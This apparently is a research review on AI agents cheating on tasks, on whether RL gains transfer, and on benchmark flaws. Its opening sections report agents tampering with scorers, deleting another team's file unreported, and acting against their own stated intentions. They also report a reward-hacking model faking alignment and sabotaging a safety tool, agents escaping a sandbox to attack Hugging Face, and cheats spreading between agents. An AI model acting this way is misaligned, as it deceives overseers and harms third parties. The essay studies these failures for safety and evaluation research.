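Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. CheatBench has no close equivalent of this case.

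These models appear in both:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49% (without sycophancy) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

CheatBench and Gray Swan's test both put the two Claude models well below the other two, so they seem to measure something in common. Their levels differ, as one would expect when cheating is more tempting on one test than on the other. But much of the apparent gap comes from comparing different models. CheatBench gave GPT-6 Astra 47% and Claude Fable 5.1 46%, while Gray Swan tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and found 0.8% and 4.1%. Unless the same version is tested on both, nobody can tell how much of the drop is real improvement.

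A model's average cheating rate can also hide large differences between categories of task. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in five of CheatBench's categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks. The rate depends partly on the agent software used to run the model. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative, the rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 model rose from 42% to 97%. Gray Swan's estimates are also rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

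The wording of a prompt also affects how often models cheat. In CheatBench, reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to submit its own work. In a chess task, the original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Agents cheated far less when asked instead to show their ability against other players, perhaps because the original wording made using a chess engine seem reasonable.

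Agents that said they might be under test cheated no less than the others. Stated intentions did not always prevent cheating either. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next action. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) suggests that such written reasoning more often justifies the cheating. Rogero quotes its finding that 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. The benchmark tested 13 models on tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%.

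METR's findings from June 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they also depended on the set-up. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks and in under 1% at a broader set of tasks. METR thought this might be because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR's tests differ from later ones, so these figures cannot be used to judge whether models have become more honest since then. Phan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on some of the same tasks as newer models. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often after finding one, so greater ability explains only part of the rise in cheating.

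According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaves on other tasks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. Around the time successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, its misconduct scores began to rise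 on all six of their other tests.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes several behaviors that nobody had trained the model to show. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

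After standard training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. For a developer who tests mainly through conversation, this is arguably worse than a model that misbehaves in both.

The researchers had more success when they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was allowed, a technique they call inoculation prompting. Misconduct in other situations fell dramatically, whereas strict warnings against cheating increased it. They think a model that cheats despite a prohibition learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and that permission to cheat prevents it from learning this. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the spread of misconduct rather than the cheating itself, so a developer still has to fix the verifier. Anthropic says it already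 uses the technique.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, from August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained agents on environments that they had deliberately made vulnerable to cheating. Phan and colleagues report that these agents attacked other organisations' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards. Both Anthropic studies made cheating easier to learn than a careful developer would, one with hints and the other with vulnerable environments. They are good evidence that learned cheating can spread to serious misconduct, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

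A similar real incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal writes that the agents had been looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor, but the agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so the incident cannot be attributed to training alone.

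Cheating can also spread between agents without more training. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

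Agents may copy an accepted cheat partly because its acceptance shows them what the task allows, but most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". If a team catches one agent cheating, removing the cheat from the shared record would therefore probably work better than leaving it there with a warning.

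## Whether training on narrow tasks carries over to others, 2025 to 2026

Fixing the verifier would stop a model from earning rewards by cheating, but the training might still not help with other tasks. People who say that narrow RL "overfits" may mean any of four things, and the evidence is different for each: the model overfits in the strict sense, its gains don't transfer to other tasks, it gains no ability it lacked before, or training damages its other skills.

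### One attempt or hundreds

Researchers often measure a model's capability by pass@*k*, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Training can raise this number for small *k* and lower it for large *k*. This can happen on a two-problem test if training makes the model much better at one problem but removes its small chance of solving the other.

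| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random *k* of them would include a correct one:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

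where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 attempts out of 10 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before training than after it.

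In a more controlled experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
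| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The pass@1 columns show overfitting in the strict sense. For the first 150 steps, the model improved almost equally on training problems and new ones. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. By the end, it had seen each training problem roughly 29 times. Its pass@1 score on new problems was still rising, so overfitting wasted much of the later training but didn't reverse the earlier gain.

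Memorisation cannot explain the fall in pass@256, because it happened on the training problems too.

### Sharpening

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already give, an effect researchers call sharpening. On a 30-problem competition exam, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 problems at least once when given many attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On a sample of 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the original had missed.

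A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hard school mathematics problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The researchers also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

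The way RL learns makes sharpening likely. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time. Otherwise all eight fail, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and may reduce that 1% to zero before training reinforces a success.

Whether the narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once cares about the rise from 10% to 28%, and 256 attempts are little use to a person who can't tell which one is right. A programmer with good tests can identify the right one, and might prefer the original model's wider range. The range also matters for further training, which can't reinforce correct answers to a problem the model never solves.

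These results do not establish that RL only sharpens existing abilities, though. Three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried very slightly raised pass@256 on new problems. The models were small by current standards, the training was short, and each problem called for a single answer. The researchers suggest that longer training, better exploration and multi-step tasks might produce abilities that the original model lacks.

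### Adding what the model lacks

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's solutions, can get past this limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on worked solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it beat the original model across the whole range of *k*. Distillation gives the smaller model solutions that it would hardly ever have found by itself.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, published a direct reply in June 2026 that combines distillation with RL. Their method repeats three steps:

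1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the student barely solves and ten just out of its reach. The student then trains on those solutions.
3. Ordinary RL follows, on a range of difficulty that leaves enough solvable problems to learn from.

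Three rounds of curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each pairing of a model and a problem as one case, the original models left 538 cases unsolved after 256 attempts. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must have failed on about 38 cases they had previously solved. Some of the changes in both directions are due to luck, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt can easily succeed or fail within 256 attempts.

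The paper's title attributes the result to RL, but its main comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the teacher's solutions. It includes the original models, ordinary RLVR and the full method, but no model trained only on the 20 solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions could extend a model's range, so the result is a good reason to combine the two methods but weaker evidence that RL alone finds new solutions.

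Ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, did better on Qwen3-8B than the averages show. It raised pass@256 on all three problem sets, from 12% to 37% on one, and beat the curriculum on two. For a Llama model of the same size, it lowered pass@256 on all three. So whether RL widens or narrows a model's range seems to depend heavily on the model. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL widened the range, and studies that find RLVR encourages correct reasoning when graders check the steps as well as the answer.

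### Better in one environment, worse in the others

A model that had merely sharpened its mathematics could still have lost ground elsewhere. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, measured this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments:

- WebShop, where the agent finds and buys a suitable product on a simulated shopping site
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck
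- ALFWorld, which sets household tasks such as slicing an apple
- SciWorld, which sets experiments in a simulated laboratory.

The model was trained with GRPO for 150 steps in one of four environments and tested in the other three. The reward was essentially for completing the task, so the model had little opportunity to game it.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other also had a supervised warm-up, in which it imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own earlier attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent for the second model, averaged over the later part of training and three repetitions.

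| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores in unfamiliar environments fell. On average, the model gained 36 points where it trained and lost a little over 4 elsewhere. That loss was large relative to the low starting scores, and training in ALFWorld nearly halved the success rate in SciWorld.

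Researchers call this kind of loss forgetting. It is worse than a failure to transfer, which would have left the other scores unchanged. The model became much better at new tasks within the environment it trained in, so this isn't overfitting in the strict sense.

Results were more mixed for the model without the warm-up. Training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut its WebShop score from 34.4% to about 15%, but training in ALFWorld or WebShop raised its Sokoban score slightly. The model had learned nearly all of its shopping skill in 20 steps of RL just beforehand, so the WebShop losses may overstate how fragile a model's abilities are in general.

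### What limited the losses

Training in SciWorld harmed performance in other environments the least, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The amount each model learned does not fully explain this order, although the SciWorld model also gained the least in its own environment. Liu and colleagues trained for longer to test whether models forget in proportion to what they learn. After 300 steps, the Sokoban model had gained 68 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld model had gained in ALFWorld. It still scored 37% in WebShop, against the ALFWorld model's 31%, though the two scored about the same in SciWorld.

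Liu and colleagues propose two other factors. One is how much the agent has to read. Descriptions of the current state averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and around 3,000 in the other environments. The second factor is how much planning the task takes, which they measured by the average number of steps, counting a failure as the maximum of 50. WebShop averaged 34 steps and the others 42 to 44. With only four environments, many other properties would match the ranking just as well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

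Training on a more realistic task didn't always carry over better. SciWorld is similar to ALFWorld but set in a laboratory, yet the model scored higher on SciWorld after training on Sokoban's abstract grid puzzles than after training on ALFWorld's household chores. Both scores were lower than before training, so Sokoban did less harm than ALFWorld but didn't teach laboratory skills.

The researchers tested the reading explanation directly by adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. For example, an agent told to slice an apple might also be told that the wall is blue. Of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, 11 improved, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average gain of nearly 3 points. This is better evidence than the ranking because nothing else about the tasks changed. The added text mostly reduced the losses in performance, and for the model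 with the warm-up, only one of nine scores ended above its starting level. One suggested addition, a monitor showing a random WebShop page, would also have given the model some exposure to an environment meant to be unfamiliar.

Reasoning step by step made a larger difference in some cases. When the model trained and acted without writing out its reasoning, the version trained in ALFWorld scored 1% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. In Sokoban, the model with the warm-up learned more without reasoning, gaining 61 points instead of 36, but it did worse in all three other environments. Liu and colleagues think that a model that has to explain its moves relies less on shortcuts that work in only one place. This is plausible, but they give no starting scores for the model without reasoning, so some of the gap may have existed before training. Reasoning also didn't always help, as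 models trained in WebShop scored higher in Sokoban without it.

The supervised warm-up protected the skills it covered but increased the loss of one it left out. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38% to 34% with the warm-up and from 34% to 15% without it. For WebShop and ALFWorld, the warm-up had used the model's own attempts, including failures, so even unselected practice seems to have helped. Sokoban was not in the warm-up, and training in WebShop cut the Sokoban score from 14% to 9% with the warm-up but left it at about 13% without. A company that knows which skills its users need can use a warm-up to protect them, but the model may get worse at skills the company didn't think to include.

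### Evidence that skills carry over

Other experiments found that RL does less damage than supervised training, the usual alternative. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the success rate under the changed rule from 11.5% to 15%, while supervised training cut it to 3.4%. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Huan and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on tasks that call for a single answer and found that RL preserved more ability in other areas than supervised training did.

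Neither result contradicts the losses in the four environments, since RL can cause less forgetting than supervised training and still cause some. RL probably causes less because it reinforces answers the model already gives, while supervised training pushes the model towards text it would not have written. The card game is also a modest test of transfer, since giving the king a new value is a much smaller change than moving from shopping to laboratory work.

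In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on one subject can improve accuracy in quite different ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four areas and tested it on all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
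| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics whatever it trained on, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems did. It improved at logic and puzzles much more from training on them directly than from training on anything else. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining but little logic and few puzzles. If so, this is another example of sharpening, in which almost any RL can draw out a skill the model already has, but training on other subjects can't supply a missing one.

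Part of the apparent transfer probably comes from the model learning to finish an answer in the expected form rather than learning science. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score to 20%, still below guessing. Learning the answer format may also help explain why Yang and colleagues saw gains where Liu and colleagues saw losses. Yang's model came straight from pretraining and still had basic habits that it could learn from any task, whereas the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions.

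The same study found that a model could forget one subject when it was later trained on another. A model trained on science scored 38% on the science test, and further training on mathematics reduced this to 25%. A model trained in the reverse order reached 41% in science and kept its performance in mathematics. Mixing subjects avoided the worst losses. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic. One trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 78% in mathematics, 27% in science and 64% in logic.

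A much larger model showed no forgetting on the tests its developers chose. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used RL to teach a 124-billion-parameter model to build small web applications, and its pass rate rose from 27% to 41%. Its scores on five other tests, which included code editing, mathematics and reasoning over long documents, rose by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, though gains that small could be due to chance. The comparison starts after a round of supervised training on web applications, so it would miss anything the model forgot during that round. The reward came from a language model applying a checklist and may itself have contained errors.

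Size might explain why this model held steady when the Llama model did not, but the two experiments also differ in their tasks, rewards and tests.

### More environments

If training in one environment teaches narrow skills, the obvious remedy is to train in many. CoinRun agents trained on a hundred levels memorised them, while those trained on thousands learned the game. The hope is that training in many environments will likewise teach more general skills.

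In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of problems separately from the number of kinds. Increasing the number of ordinary programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little benefit, because the gains levelled off early with either set. They then held the total at 20,000 and trained one model only on writing a function from a description and examples. They trained another on 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three more: finding an input that gives a certain output, predicting a program's output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

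The model trained on four kinds of problem did better than the single-environment model on mathematics, which neither had trained on. On programming, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. The single-environment model also improved on easy programming problems but got worse on medium ones, and the mixed training avoided this. Because both models had the same training budget, the benefit must have come from the variety of problems rather than the quantity of training. However, all four environments involved code, and predicting a program's output is not very different from solving a mathematics problem.

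Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, varied the number of environments more widely. Each environment imitates a set of software tools, such as those of an online shop or a travel service. They trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 or 85 environments, using supervised training followed by RL, and tested them on unseen tools in multi-turn conversations. Scores rose each time, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They call this diminishing returns and suggest that later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the last step added 10 environments and the one before it added 25, so the last gain would be only 40% as large even if every environment were equally useful.

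Their other results give a better reason to doubt that improvement depends mainly on the number of environments. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 29.2 across four sets of tests before training and 33.4 after training on the 85 environments. The same model averaged 28.7 after training on a rival collection of 526 environments. The two projects differed in many other ways, including how they built their tasks.

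The areas covered in training also seem to have mattered. One of the tests has the model act as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The 85 training environments covered seven areas, including travel and commerce but not telecoms. After training, all three models improved in the shop, two of the three improved at the airline, and all three got worse at the telephone company, where the largest model fell from 22% to 13%. A few hundred test cases are too few to be sure, but this is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned the areas they trained on more than customer service in general.

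### Two views of breadth

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known argument that current training produces narrow skill. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he tried to explain why models did so well on difficult tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. He described a coding model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

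Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resembled the first, only more so. He attributed this partly to companies, which want good scores on release and so build training environments that resemble the tests. He also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, since a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone designing a reward.

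These two parts need different remedies. If the problem is that companies train for the tests, training in a wider range of environments should help. If models generalise badly whatever they train on, more environments will add separate skills, but the models will still struggle with unfamiliar jobs.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, support training across many environments, provided the environments really differ. They distinguish new tasks from new environments. Asking a household robot to wash a cup instead of slicing an apple is a new task under the same rules. A new environment changes the rules, meaning which actions are available, what they lead to, what the agent can observe or what feedback it gets. A change doesn't count if nothing the agent tried could detect it. They argue that no fixed strategy works under many different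 sets of rules, so an agent that has to succeed under all of them must learn to work out the rules as it goes.

That argument comes from a position paper, not an experiment. A large enough network can instead learn each set of rules separately and recognise which one applies, as agents did with mazes they had memorised. Zhang and colleagues would answer that memorising becomes harder as the number of environments grows. This was true for small agents in generated levels, but nobody has shown how many environments it would take for a language model, or whether people can build environments that differ enough.

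The progress of leading models since Sutskever spoke is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his view, in which RL on checkable tasks teaches only those tasks and steadily erodes all other abilities. By late 2026 the models had improved at mathematics, programming, computer security and forecasting together, and had proved theorems that no person had proved. This doesn't show that skills transferred from one area to another, because companies may have trained their models on each of these skills, and pretraining has improved too. Companies rarely publish their full list of training environments, so outsiders usually can't check.

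Gains can be uneven across tasks, as they were in OpenAI's own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

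Sutskever's account would fit this gap if the agents had practised something like monitoring but nothing like serving code. But monitoring a run may be easier, with clearer signs of success and fewer ways to break something else. Serving code may also depend on internal systems that the agents knew little about, or staff may have given them harder tasks of that kind. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A company could test them by leaving one kind of work out of a model's training and measuring performance on it before and after, as Liu and colleagues did with their small model.

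## Benchmarks and single numbers as targets for general capability, 2019 to 2026

Developers raise scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, through selection as well as training. They compare many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Customers, investors and rival companies look at the same scores. A benchmark that stands in for general capability can therefore come under heavy optimisation pressure even if no company uses it as a reward.

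### Skill that developers can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argued that skill at a task does not measure generality, because developers can produce the skill with enough training data or build it into the system. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years with a small selection of the game's characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level needed only days to find ways to beat it reliably, though it still won the great majority of its games.

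Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, a task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system encountered in training. Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, and the difficulty is 5 for both. The one that needed 10 units of knowledge and experience scores 0.5, and the one that needed 1,000 scores 0.005. A system that had already seen every test case would score zero. The exact definitions rely on the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given behaviour, which nobody can calculate in general.

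As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Developers soon optimised for ARC as well. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the second version was a response to systems that had beaten the first with large amounts of computing power. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

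*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which measures efficiency directly. It puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment and counts the moves the agent needs to solve it. An agent beats the benchmark if it needs no more moves than people do, on average, across environments that the designers keep private. But the count starts when the agent enters the environment, so it leaves out everything the developer spent beforehand. A company could pay to train an agent on thousands of similar games, the kind of spending that worried Chollet. The count also leaves out computing time, so an agent that computes for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same number of moves without delay.

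*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a different objection, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. It seems fair to treat a good ARC result in the same way, as evidence of some generality, without taking a poor result to rule out broad competence elsewhere.

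### New photographs for an old test

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories, was a good test of whether years of competition over one benchmark make its scores worthless, as Chollet's argument might suggest, because researchers had been tuning models to the same 50,000 test images for most of a decade.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new ones. If the later models had merely fitted the old test set, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

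The researchers attributed most of the drop to slightly harder photographs. When they chose photographs whose labels people agreed on most often, the models did a little better than on the original test. So a score of 76% depended heavily on who picked the photographs and how, though the models' ranking was fairly robust.

The new photographs showed that models had mostly not overfitted in the strict sense. This does not contradict Chollet, because nobody tested whether a model that was better at ImageNet was also better at anything else.

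### The best of many results

ImageNet's large test set gave it some protection against the inflation that comes from reporting only the best of many results. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, and reports the highest score. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The company would report roughly 83%. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the same selection would add only about a third of a point. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

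Companies do test many versions of a model and select the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The winning score in such a selection is partly luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A second, independent test of the winner would show how much of the score was luck.

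### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A second test does not help if the model has already seen its answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became the standard measure of coding ability. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests.

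In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

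In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the description. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, though its description covered only one.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

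Some models had inside knowledge of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, and all three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a task. GPT-5 adjusted its questions over 15 turns, so the models may have recalled more than they use in an ordinary attempt. But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning a parameter from the project's release notes that was missing from the task description.

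Some tests in SWE-bench Verified required names that the tasks did not state, and some models had already seen the answers. These two faults made each other worse. Skill is little help in guessing an unstated name, so the faulty tasks favoured models that could remember it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be harmless, since a capable model can guess an unstated requirement. Others come from tests too weak to detect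 an incomplete fix, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

Older benchmarks had the same problem with less at stake. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so models cannot legitimately score much above 93%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them.

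Agents pose another risk because they can sometimes access the software that grades their work. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known agent benchmarks and found ways to score highly without doing the tasks, with near-perfect scores on most of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they needed only a short file that changed how the testing program reported its results. The audit does not show that any company's published score came from cheating. But current agents do cheat when they get a tempting opportunity, so evaluators need to check how an agent achieved a high score.

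### Tests closer to the job

After a benchmark's grading is fixed, its task may still differ from the work people care about. METR found that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison. The low score is useful because it leaves room for improvement. However, METR's study showed that maintainers are inconsistent, and a benchmark has to turn their standards into a procedure that gives the same verdict every time. Once developers optimise for that procedure, models can learn to satisfy it without meeting the standards.

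OpenAI has used GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. This guards against leaks and crude grading, but OpenAI says it takes a lot of resources.

METR's own best-known measure, the time horizon, has also been criticized for using unrealistic tasks. It is the time skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people, many of them its own contacts. METR had acknowledged that the tasks are all scored automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. These features probably inflate the time horizon more than its growth rate. But if companies train mainly on tasks that a program can score, the growth rate would be inflated too, because models would improve faster on METR's tasks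 than on ordinary work.

### Pooling the benchmarks

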